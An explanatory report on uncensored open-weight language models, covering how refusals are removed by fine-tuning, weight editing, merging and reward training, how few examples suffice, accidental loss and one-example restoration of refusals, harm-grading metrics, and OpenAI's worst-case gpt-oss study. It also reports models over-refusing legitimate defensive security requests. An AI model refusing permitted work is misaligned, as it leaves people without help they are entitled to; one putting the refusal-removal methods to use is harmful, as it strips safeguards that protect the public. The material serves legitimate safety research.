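# Training data, refusal removal and the spread of uncensored language models

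## How models learn to refuse and what an uncensored model is

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word or word fragment and adding it. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Developers train most public models to decline harmful requests. An uncensored model answers most such requests, either because someone removed its refusals or because nobody trained it to refuse. Thousands are free to download, and most are derived from ordinary models released by companies such as Meta, Alibaba, Google and Mistral.

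### From predicting text to declining requests

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights so that it predicts the text better. Nearly all of the model's later abilities, from grammar to programming to organic chemistry, start in pretraining. The result is a base model, which makes a poor assistant. If a user asks for the capital of Peru, a base model may give the answer or write five more quiz questions, since web pages contain both patterns.

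The developer then trains the base model on instructions, which are examples of requests with good replies, and after that on preferences, which are sets of replies where people or other models have marked the better one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes two common ways to use these comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a second model to predict which reply people would prefer, and uses its scores to adjust the first. Direct preference optimization adjusts the model's weights directly from the comparisons, without the second model. Refusal training is part of both stages. Some of the examples show a harmful request being declined, and some of the comparisons favour the reply that declines. This takes a great deal of human labour at the large companies, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*,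 an NPR story, and the trained models still answer some harmful requests and refuse some innocuous ones.

Refusal training, like every other stage of training, uses examples to adjust a model's weights, so further training on different examples can change them again. Refusal training also does not undo pretraining. When a model declines to explain something, the information usually remains in its weights.

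### What changes when the weights are public

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes the difference between closed and open-weight models as one of control. A closed model's developer can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who uses it and for what. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can run, alter and pass on, and nobody can recall it. If the developer finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, existing copies of the old one still work. Deleting the original from a website doesn't help much either. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the security firm 10a Labs, found repackaged copies under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites.

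Closed services also tend to run separate filters that screen requests and replies. Someone who runs a model at home can leave those out, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls disabling them trivial. Safety then depends mostly on the safeguards built into the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that retraining on harmful examples can disable these too, and that nobody yet knows how well newer tamper-resistant designs hold up against real attackers. But open weights also have benefits, because they spread power over the technology more widely and let outside researchers study safety on the actual model, which closed services rarely allow.

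### Willing and able

Suppose a developer trains a model to decline every question about chess. Someone then downloads the weights and trains the model further on chess questions with answers, until it never declines one. If the pretraining text included few games, the model will recommend illegal moves in a confident tone. The extra training let the model use the chess knowledge it already had and perhaps added a little. A large enough set of good lessons would add more.

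Willingness is whether a model will answer a harmful request, and capability is whether its answer would help someone do harm. Misuse requires both. Removing refusals makes a model more willing but does not make a weak model more capable.

Uncensored models also differ from jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick an unaltered model into answering. A jailbreak leaves the weights unchanged, and the provider of a closed model can patch against it. An uncensored model does not need such a prompt to answer. Of the 50 test requests Sokhansanj put to uncensored models, 47 were plain requests with no attempt at manipulation.

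Base models are hard to classify because they lack refusals even though nobody removed any. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a census of uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights, includes models that never had safeguards, and its most downloaded entry is an ordinary base model from Mistral. 10a Labs counts only models from which someone intentionally removed the safeguards, so the two surveys' totals describe different populations. Refusals also don't cleanly separate modified models from unmodified ones. In Sokhansanj's test, the modified models still refused some requests, while one unmodified model, a DeepSeek release, complied with 39% of them.

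### Four routes and two kinds of data

Uncensored models arise in four ways:

- Further training, or fine-tuning, continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples that contain few refusals or none.
- Direct weight editing suppresses refusals by altering the weights without training on answers; people call one common form abliteration.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, often to join an uncensored model with a more skilled one.
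- Compression stores a model's weights at lower precision, or drops some of them, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

Only the first route trains on example answers, although a merged or compressed model may inherit the effects of such training from its parents. Lin and colleagues randomly sampled twelve models from each route, gave 55 harmful requests to each one and to the models they came from, and counted the replies that contained no refusal.

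| Route | Trains on example answers | Parent models, replies without refusal | Resulting models, replies without refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Yes | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Direct weight editing | No | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | No | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | No | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Merging and compression pass on uncensored behaviour that a model already has. Further training and direct editing create it, with similar increases of about 57 and 56 percentage points. The one-point gap is weak evidence of a difference between the two methods, since the parent models differ and the sample is only twelve models. There is probably a selection effect too, because people who try to uncensor a model and fail have little reason to upload the result. Still, direct editing uses no example answers and gets about as far on this measure as further training, which depends on them. That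 is hard to reconcile with any theory that treats data as the central factor.

Further training uses two kinds of data. A refusal-filtered dataset, which Lin and colleagues call "de-aligned", is ordinary conversation data with the refusals removed. It need not contain anything harmful, but a base model that learns to follow instructions from it does not learn to refuse. A harmful-answer dataset, which they call "toxic", contains harmful content or answers to harmful requests, so it includes direct examples of the unwanted behaviour.

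The difference between harmful-answer and refusal-filtered datasets matters for judging whether training data is scarce. A cooperative example is a training example that pairs a request a safety-trained model would decline with an answer. Harmful-answer datasets can supply these directly, but a person or model has to write the answers. Refusal-filtered datasets may contain hardly any, and they are made from the most common kind of chat data. If refusal-filtered data were enough for most purposes, it would be hard to call data scarce.

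### Counting answers and grading them

The compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers in part or in full. Sokhansanj's 20 modified models averaged 80.0% and his 5 unmodified ones averaged 19.2%. He counted nonsense and failed runs as non-compliance. Lin and colleagues used a cruder measure for the figures in the table, counting a reply as compliant if it contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases.

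A reply can avoid refusing and still be useless. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce an earlier paper's claim of a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just by translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic. The replies they got were mostly empty or incoherent, but each would be counted as a full success if success only meant not refusing.

A graded harmfulness score tries to measure the content. The one that Souly and colleagues built has a language model judge whether the reply is a refusal (1 if so, 0 if not), and rate how specific and how convincing it is, each on a five-point scale that they convert to run from 0 to 1. Then

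$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does a rambling answer that rates lowest on both scales. A vague but relevant answer with 0.25 on each scale scores 0.25. To check the grader, Souly and colleagues paid five people to label 1,361 replies. Searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it tended to rank the jailbreak methods in the opposite order from the human ranking (a rank correlation of −0.39). Their own grader was off by 0.01 on average, with a correlation of 0.85.

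Graded scores also have problems. In *HarmMetric Eval*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) count a reply as harmful only if it is unsafe, relevant to the request and useful, and they tested nearly 20 existing measures against that standard. The best measure scored 0.823 out of 1. Graders built on language models tended to overrate replies that agree enthusiastically but provide nothing useful, even when instructed to treat these as harmless.

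*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses the StrongREJECT grader but adds another for fine-tuned models, to catch replies that copy the structure of a harmful answer without any actionable information. Training examples probably teach the form of an answer (the headings, numbered steps and confident tone) more readily than the substance. The StrongREJECT score is also limited in what it can show, because Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with Internet access could answer well within an hour. A high score therefore shows that a model can do about as well as a patient search, which falls short of expert help.

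### Why people want fewer refusals

The best-documented complaint is over-refusal, where a model declines a legitimate request. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The three models tested refused 12.2% of them. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, the work of closing off weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Stating that one had permission made refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization, but 13.7% when the researchers rephrased the same tasks without it.

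Those models date from 2024, and the refusal count includes vague, watered-down replies, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. Meta's model, the only open-weight one of the three, refused least often, at 6.6% compared with 19.5% for the strictest closed model. The study is good evidence that refusals can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence that defenders need to remove refusals from open-weight models in particular.

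An AI security executive told Michigan Public that models without guardrails also help to catch bad actors, and a terrorism researcher said police might use one to simulate possible attacks. Refusals can get in the way of scientific research too. For *CausalDetox* (2026), a project on making models less toxic, the researchers needed toxic sentences paired with clean rewrites, but two Llama models refused so often that they switched to another model. Some people want uncensored models for writing fiction, much of it sexual, and others object on principle to a few companies deciding what a machine may say.

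It is hard to tell how common each of these motives is, because most of the use happens on private computers. 10a Labs classed 25% of 1,643 public software projects built around uncensored models as explicitly malicious. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous, since the same function could serve legitimate or harmful ends. Many of the legitimate users probably need a model that refuses the right things, rather than one that refuses nothing. Sokhansanj suggests that models which adapt to the values of a community or a person might draw some of these users away from uncensored ones.

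### The claim about data

Sokhansanj found no systematic link between a model's size and how often it complied after modification, and suggested that uncensoring is "more a function of technique and training data". A test of 20 finished models can't separate the effects of those two factors. The stronger claim is that data is the main constraint, because good cooperative examples are scarce and their availability largely determines how many uncensored models exist and how far they spread.

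If that is right, compliance should rise with the number and quality of the examples and stop rising without them. Uncensored models should cluster around a few good datasets and appear after those datasets do, and new releases should drop noticeably when a popular dataset is withdrawn. The claim is weaker if a small or sloppy set of examples is enough, if editing the weights directly works as well with no example answers, or if the number of models rises with new tools, new base models and easier packaging while the available datasets stay much the same.

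Training data may affect a model's willingness to answer differently from its capability. A few examples might be enough to make a model answer, but useful answers on a difficult subject depend on knowledge from pretraining or from a dataset that experts wrote. Even if evidence showed that data hardly affects the compliance rate, data could still matter for the quality of the answers.

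## How many examples it takes and whether their quality matters

If good cooperative examples are the scarce ingredient, removing refusals should take a lot of them. The earliest measurements already pointed the other way. As *Uncensored AI in the Wild* recounts, about 100 hand-picked examples and an hour or so on a consumer graphics card made Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, answer almost every harmful request it used to decline. Another team stripped most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200. (That price probably covers the computing and leaves out the work of writing examples.)

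Similar numbers of examples removed the safeguards of closed models whose developers let customers train them. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qi and colleagues did the same to another GPT model with ten examples, for under $0.20. Fewer examples might also have worked in both cases.

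Zhang and colleagues trained three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful questions with answers. The share of harmful test requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 1.5% to 95.5% in Llama 3.1, from 23.6% to 98.5% in Mistral and from 12.1% to 98.8% in Qwen 2.5. With 500 or 1,000 examples the share came close to 100%, so the first hundred produced nearly all of the increase. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence, treats ten harmful examples as enough for a demanding stress test.

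Compliance rises with the number of examples, but by about a hundred it is so close to its maximum that adding more makes no noticeable difference, at least in models of this size.

### Losing refusals by accident

Training examples can weaken refusals even if they are harmless or uncooperative. Companies routinely train open-weight models further on their own material, and can cause this unintentionally. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on everyday instructions with harmless answers, then had another model judge the trained models' replies to a standard set of harmful requests. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects, on which random guessing scores about 25%.

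They compared ordinary training, which can change all of a model's weights, with a lighter method called low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The results for Llama were:

| Harmless examples | Weights that training could change | Harmful answers | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 | All | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 5,000 | All | 71.2% | 28.0% |
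| 100 | Small added set | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 | Small added set | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Qwen's share of harmful answers rose from 7.3% to 63.6% after ordinary training on 100 examples, and a second set of harmless instructions had similar effects on both models. Extra refusal training beforehand gave surprisingly little protection. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on 10,000 additional refusal examples, which reduced harmful answers to 0%, but training on 100 harmless examples then raised the share back to 59.6%.

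The table also shows that whether 100 examples are enough depends on the training method as well as on the examples. When training could change all the weights, 5,000 examples did no more damage than 100. With the lighter method, 100 examples did no damage and 5,000 did a good deal.

Other experiments found smaller losses of refusals. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on harmless tasks (database queries, school mathematics and chat summaries), the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to between 7.6% and 30.9%. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three models on seven tasks and found that the more aggressive of two training settings weakened refusals much more. It also generally gave better results on the tasks, so a user with no interest in refusals has a reason to choose it.

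Harmless training can appear to make a model safer. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, used the lighter method on four models and tested them with 1,840 unsafe questions. Both 8-billion-parameter models gave about as many harmful answers as before. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 27.0% harmful answers to 8.5% in the version that was best at school mathematics. The direction of the change sometimes depended on the benchmark. A Llama model trained on mathematics looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

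Fraser and colleagues tested what makes harmless training data weaken a model's refusals. They took two ordinary instruction datasets, kept the questions, and replaced the answers with ones generated by the model itself. Training on these new answers weakened refusals far less than training on the originals, which suggests that the damage comes mostly from the unfamiliar content or style of the answers and little from training itself. Guo and colleagues found that even the examples that seemed least likely to conflict with safety training raised harmful answers to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random selection. The two findings are compatible, since those mild examples still contained answers that someone else had written.

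Models can lose their refusals accidentally when trained on ordinary instruction data, which is among the most abundant kinds of data. This is a serious problem for the claim that data is the main constraint. Harmful examples remove refusals more dependably, though. In experiments by Zhang, He and colleagues, harmful examples took Llama to 95.5%, while the most damaging harmless task took it to 30.9%. Someone who wants an uncensored model and has such examples would still do better to use them.

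Closed models may be less likely to lose their refusals by accident. When Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on the same kind of harmless data through OpenAI's service, it complied with fewer harmful requests than before. They suspect OpenAI adds safeguards during or after the training. Anyone who trains a downloaded model would have to add such safeguards themselves.

### Why so little is enough

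The usual explanation is that later training mostly changes a model's behaviour and leaves its pretrained knowledge alone. The model can already recognise harmful subjects, and refusal training teaches it to refuse when they come up. This is a small change compared with learning the subjects, so another small change can undo it.

Guo and colleagues looked for this inside the Llama model that had received 10,000 extra refusal examples. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and one can estimate from the state at each layer which word the model would produce if the processing stopped there. They compared words that typically open a refusal with words that typically open an answer:

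$$\text{margin} = \text{highest score of a refusal word} - \text{highest score of a compliance word}$$

A positive margin means that the refusal word scores higher than the compliance word. Before the harmless training, the margin became positive in the late layers. Afterwards, it never did. The refusal score still rose through the layers, so some signal for refusing had survived, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher.

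Two further tests are less convincing than they look. When the researchers forced replies to open with an apology, harmful answers from the same model fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. They infer that the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. But text that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal whatever the request, so the test needs harmless requests for comparison. They also copied the internal state at the last layer from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the margin. That state very nearly determines the first word, so copying it should restore almost all of the margin. Copying earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it places the change late in the network.

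*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other explanations, including that safety training affects little beyond the opening of a reply, that it occupies a small fraction of the weights, and that further training pulls a model back towards its pretraining. It's hard to choose between these on present evidence, and more than one may be true. Any of them would explain why small amounts of data have such large effects on a model's willingness to comply.

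If training on harmless instructions only switched off refusals near the output, general knowledge should have stayed intact. Guo and colleagues call the loss of ability mild, but Llama's exam score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and was close to chance after 5,000. Qwen fits the explanation better, since its score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7% after 100 examples. So does Llama under the lighter training method, where 5,000 examples brought the rate of harmful answers to 44.8% and lowered the exam score by only about three points. The explanation seems right for gentle training, but rougher training damages knowledge along with refusals, so the model becomes less capable as it becomes more willing to answer harmful requests.

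### One example in the other direction

If refusals are a thin layer of behaviour over surviving knowledge, restoring them should be about as easy as removing them. Zhang, He and colleagues tested this by training the damaged models on a single example, a general question about getting round security checks followed by a short refusal. They had assembled 256 harmful requests paired with refusals and used an algorithm to select the most useful pair.

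The repair cut Llama's rate of harmful answers from 95.5% back to 0%. Mistral's rate fell from 98.5% to 16.4% and Qwen's from 98.8% to 10.0%, both slightly below their original rates. The repair also worked on models trained on 1,000 harmful examples, and it barely changed performance on ordinary tasks. Guo and colleagues needed somewhat more refusal examples for their models, ten after training on 100 harmless examples and 50 after training on 5,000.

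Zhang, He and colleagues explain the result by looking at how training on each refusal example would change the weights. In Llama 3.1, 20 directions out of thousands accounted for 92% of that change. The directions for one general example also overlapped heavily with the average for all 256 (0.88 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap). Different refusals therefore push the weights in nearly the same way, and a second example mostly repeats the first. Harmful examples, they report, push in nearly the opposite direction. If cooperative examples are as repetitive as refusals, that would explain why the curve is flat above a hundred.

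These models had all been through refusal training before the damage, and Mistral and Qwen recovered only to roughly their earlier levels. A single example seems to revive a distinction that the model had already learned, and there is no reason to think it could teach that distinction to a base model that never had it. The choice of example also mattered. With refusals about one narrow topic, up to 16.4% of Llama 2's answers were still harmful, compared with at most 0.3% with general refusals. Steady scores on general benchmarks rule out a model that refuses everything, but a model that scores 0% for harmful answers could still have become more likely to refuse borderline requests.

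As a safeguard, single-example repair helps people who lost their model's refusals by accident. Someone who removed them on purpose won't run it.

### The argument that quality is the constraint

A defender of the data claim can concede that few examples are needed and still argue that their quality matters. The cheap way to produce examples is to have a strong model write them, but *CausalDetox* found that strong models decline exactly the requests that matter here. People can write the answers instead, but experts are expensive and many wouldn't take the job. That leaves amateurs and weaker models, whose answers contain mistakes. A model trained on those answers learns the mistakes along with the willingness to answer, so on this argument even a hundred good examples could be hard to get.

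I would expect each of these steps to hold in some cases, but how much bad data matters is an empirical question.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in coding, finance, health and law, and varied the share of wrong answers from 10% to 90%. They then asked the models 100 new questions in each subject and had another model grade the replies.

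The paper contradicts itself about the outcome. Its abstract says that 10–25% wrong data sharply lowers performance, its conclusion says that safety falls as well, and its results section calls the effects of the same amount insignificant. The detailed figures support the results section. These are for the obviously wrong answers:

| Wrong answers in the training data | Problematic code replies | Dangerous finance replies | Excellent finance replies |
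|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 4% | 0 | 89 |
| 10% | 3% | 0 | 16 |
| 25% | 5% | 0 | 14 |
| 50% | 10% | 10 | 17 |
| 75% | 29% | 51 | 6 |
| 90% | 49% | 72 | 2 |

The finance columns are counts out of roughly 100 replies. Serious faults become common only when at least half of the data is wrong. On questions unrelated to finance, the finance models gave no malicious replies until three quarters of their training data was wrong, and the coding models gave none however much of theirs was wrong.

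In the last column, excellent replies drop from 89 to 16 with only 10% wrong data, then barely change between 10% and 50%. That would be odd if the wrong answers caused the drop, so the column may not support the steep version. More likely, the training data as a whole, including its correct answers, was plainer than what GPT-4o writes unaided. A model trained on fully correct data would have settled this, but Ouyang and colleagues didn't train one and plotted the untouched model instead.

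On these figures, a model copies the faults of its examples mainly when most of the examples are faulty. A set of cooperative examples with perhaps a quarter of the answers wrong might work nearly as well as a clean one. However, GPT-4o already answered 96–100% of these questions acceptably, so it had good answers to fall back on. A weaker model on a harder subject would not, and errors in the data could then matter much more.

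Research on teaching refusals gives stronger evidence that quality matters. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that 700 safety examples selected from a collection of 40,000 gave about the same protection as the full collection. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) reports a better balance between safety and usefulness from 2,400 examples than from much larger datasets. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues mixed safety examples into ordinary task data, at 1% of the total. Llama 3 gave harmful answers 59.2% of the time when those examples were selected at random and 13.7% when they were selected carefully.

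Quality has a special meaning in these studies, however. In one test, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues replaced every safe answer with the same stock refusal, so the writing could not differ. The examples that helped most were those the model had been getting wrong. None of these studies shows that the same holds for cooperative examples, but if it does, a good set would be one chosen well from existing material, which is much cheaper than commissioning experts to write new ones.

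The small number of examples needed weakens the argument further. Even at an hour each, a hundred answers would take only a hundred hours to write. A developer can also avoid writing answers, either by editing the model's weights directly or by rewarding the model for complying, which OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss before release.

### Ending refusals and giving expert help

Even very low-quality examples can evidently end a model's refusals, since training on harmless instructions sometimes does it. Training a model to give expert help takes better examples. A hundred answers from a beginner would get the chess model to answer, but teaching it to play like a master would take master-level lessons, probably a great many.

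Most safety scores don't distinguish between these outcomes. Fraser and colleagues describe two models, both trained on the same harmless data, that were asked for insults to use at a family dinner. The grader counted both as complying. One produced a string of abuse, which a separate tool rated 0.90 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The other wrote a vague sentence about the economy and scored 0.04. As training continued, the Llama models complied more often, but the average toxicity of their answers changed much less.

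Vishnubhotla and colleagues found the same gap on a wider range of requests. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates in all four of their models, and in the smallest one the two often moved in opposite directions. Harmfulness scores can also be wrong. A Qwen model trained on multiple-choice science questions tended to answer harmful requests with a single letter, and the grader marked many of those letters as unsafe. This probably explains much of the rise in measured harmfulness, from 27.0% to 48.7%, in the version that was best at the science questions.

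StrongREJECT does grade content, but a patient search can answer its questions, so it can't show whether better training data produces expert help. A cleaner test would train some copies of a model on expert answers about a difficult but harmless subject and others on the same number of amateur answers, then have experts grade the results blind. Without such a test, the claim that data quality is the limiting factor remains plausible for expert help but poorly supported for a model's willingness to answer.

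### How far to trust small differences

Random variation between training runs would affect even a well-designed comparison of datasets. Fraser and colleagues trained two small open-weight models on two harmless datasets and repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines details such as the order of the examples. They scored each model on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the same model with the same data and settings scored 0.73 on one run and 0.82 on another, a difference of about 40 answers.

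Some of the noise arises because models usually pick their words partly at random. When given the same hateful request twice, one model scolded the user the first time and wrote a racist attack the second. The noise was also generally larger after further training, which is a problem because the trained models are the ones people want to compare.

Chance can't plausibly explain the large effects in this area, such as Llama going from 6.2% to 75.4%, or from 95.5% to 0%. Differences of a few points between datasets could be due to chance, especially since many experiments run each condition only once. Guo and colleagues averaged two runs, but their two harmless datasets still can't be ranked, because one did more damage to Llama, by 8.5 points, and the other did more damage to Qwen, by 10. Showing that one set of cooperative examples is five points better than another would require repeated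 runs on several models.

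## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss before release

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers altered the larger of the two versions to estimate the worst that other people could do with it. Developers of open-weight models usually report how often the finished model refuses unsafe requests, but this is of limited use because anyone can remove the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes what the researchers tried and what the altered model could do. OpenAI did not release the altered versions.

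The study aimed to change both the model's willingness and its capability, by ending its refusals and making it as skilled as possible in biology and cybersecurity. These are two of the three fields in which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules on severe risks, tracks dangerous abilities. The third is AI self-improvement, where the researchers thought the model was far from dangerous and unlikely to get much closer with a little more training. A model reaches the framework's High threshold in biology when it gives novices enough real help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI wanted to know whether an altered gpt-oss would reach High, and whether it would be more dangerous than the open models people could already download.

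### The assumed adversary

Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good equipment for training models, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed this adversary couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 an hour, which is my assumption, that would be about $4 million, so the adversary's budget could be of the same order as the cost of the run. The adversary mainly lacks the knowledge and the earlier experiments that made the run work.

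The attacker considered in this test could be a company or a government agency, which is very different from a hobbyist who strips the refusals from a small model for a few dollars. The researchers also used OpenAI's best internal training methods, which few outsiders have.

Most developers describe the adversary less explicitly than OpenAI does. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that tests before release routinely leave the adversary vague, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare. He proposes describing adversaries by six attributes, including money, technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject and available time. OpenAI's description covers money and technical skill well but sets no time limit, and it is unclear how much biology the adversary knows, which matters for the specialist data.

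### Ending refusals by reward

OpenAI trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, and it then refused close to 0% of them. It kept its general ability, as measured by tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

A cooperative example pairs a request with an answer that complies, and the answer takes more work to produce. When a developer uses reinforcement learning, nobody has to write the answers, because the model generates its own and training makes the compliant ones more likely. The developer still needs requests, but published safety tests contain many.

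Because the model writes its own answers, the argument that good examples are hard to obtain mostly doesn't apply. This may also help explain why general ability survived. Fraser and colleagues found that training on harmless examples weakened refusals much less when the model had written the answers itself, and unfamiliar answers could plausibly damage general ability too. However, the method limits the model to what it already knows or can look up.

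A model that rarely refuses can still give poor answers. One of OpenAI's biology tests gives some evidence of answer quality, because it asks for long answers to questions about creating biological threats and grades them against detailed expert criteria. The released model scored about 0% because it always refused. The altered versions scored above the approximate expert level of 20%, even though OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the pretraining data. The released model therefore already had much of the ability the test measures, at least when it could use a web browser.

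I think this rules out the strongest form of the data claim, that nobody can make a capable uncensored model without a supply of good written answers. It is weaker evidence about the people who make most uncensored models. Wallace and colleagues don't report how many requests they used or what this step cost, and training by reward generally takes more skill and computing than training on a hundred examples. Written answers may still be the convenient option for someone without those resources, but they aren't essential, because direct weight editing also needs no answers and is much cheaper.

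### What the altered model could do in biology

The researchers trained the model further on biology material and on using a web browser to raise its capability. They then compared it with human experts and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High.

| Biology test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Altered gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
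| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | About level |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a strong one | Below both | Below |
| Correcting unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below | Below |

The altered model did well on questions it could answer from text but poorly when it had to work out why an experiment had gone wrong. For the last test, scientists with doctorates wrote out protocols they had used that can't be found online, then described the result of a mistake in one step. The model had to identify the mistake. No model, including o3, matched a strong expert, defined as one at the 80th percentile of the scientists tested.

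Early experiments had shown that the model trailed experts most at correcting protocols, so Wallace and colleagues added training data aimed at that skill. Another model generated the data from existing protocols. The model remained weak at the task, so practice on machine-made errors wasn't enough, but the test didn't show whether the same amount of material from experienced laboratory scientists would have closed the gap.

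The altered gpt-oss differed little from other open models. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. With browsing, the altered gpt-oss performed on average about as well as o3 and roughly 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model. Two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out too late for SecureBio's tests, so OpenAI compared them itself and found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss.

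Both the altered gpt-oss and the original were clearly ahead of the other open models on the unpublished protocols. That lead came from OpenAI's ordinary training, so it isn't evidence of what an adversary could add.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase publicly available biological capability without advancing the frontier much.

### Little gain in cybersecurity

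The cybersecurity results are less dramatic. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles where the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges held back for testing, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but within the margin of error, and 3 points below o3. In five simulated networks, where a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish, no model succeeded without hints.

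Removing refusals couldn't help with these tasks, because the original model never refused them. Browsing didn't help much either. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%.

Most of the failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools, ignored hints or abandoned promising approaches too early. These problems had little to do with knowledge of cybersecurity, so more specialist data might not fix them. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-funded group searching published code for weaknesses might be able to make that many attempts, but that an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system would be put off.

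In cybersecurity, the altered model seems to have been limited by its general ability to carry out long tasks. Better models have more of this ability, and anyone who downloads one gets it without collecting any data.

### Data that takes an expert to assemble

In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology data probably takes more expertise than a novice has. They use this to interpret the results, because the High threshold in biology concerns how much a model helps novices. If the altered model falls short of High even with this data, a novice working alone with gpt-oss should fall further short. The test therefore gives a rough upper limit on the danger from such a novice.

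The weak point is the assumption that a novice is "working alone", because an expert could assemble the data once, train a model on it and upload the result. A novice would then only need to download the file. The difficulty of collecting the data therefore limits how many people can make a more capable model, but not how many can use one.

The remark does support a narrower version of the data claim, that a lack of expert subject data is a separate constraint from a lack of cooperative examples. Someone who wants to remove refusals can use answers the model writes itself, but those answers can't supply laboratory knowledge that wasn't in its training. Wallace and colleagues list the shortage of expert data among their study's limitations. They describe their collection as fairly small and patchy, with many puzzles about codes and ciphers but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real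 software. If OpenAI had trouble collecting enough of this data, most other groups would have more trouble.

It's hard to say how much the data would help, though. The biology model improved because it stopped refusing, browsed better and was trained on specialist data, and Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the first two. They report results for a version that had only its refusals removed, but not for one that had the browsing training without the specialist data, which would have isolated the effect of that data. The specialist data may have contributed little because there was too little of it, much of it was the wrong kind, or gpt-oss had already learned most of what it could from such data. In the first two cases, a large expert dataset would be dangerous and worth guarding. In the third, it would add little to any model that already had a thorough scientific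 training.

### The gap grows with the model

OpenAI studied one model in depth. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, made a simpler measurement on ten, from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. They define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. To estimate that capability, they multiply two numbers:

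$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance rate}$$

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions on a related but harmless subject that the model gets right. The researchers count the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so they can measure its knowledge even if it would refuse to reply. They measure the compliance rate on a separate set of openly harmful requests.

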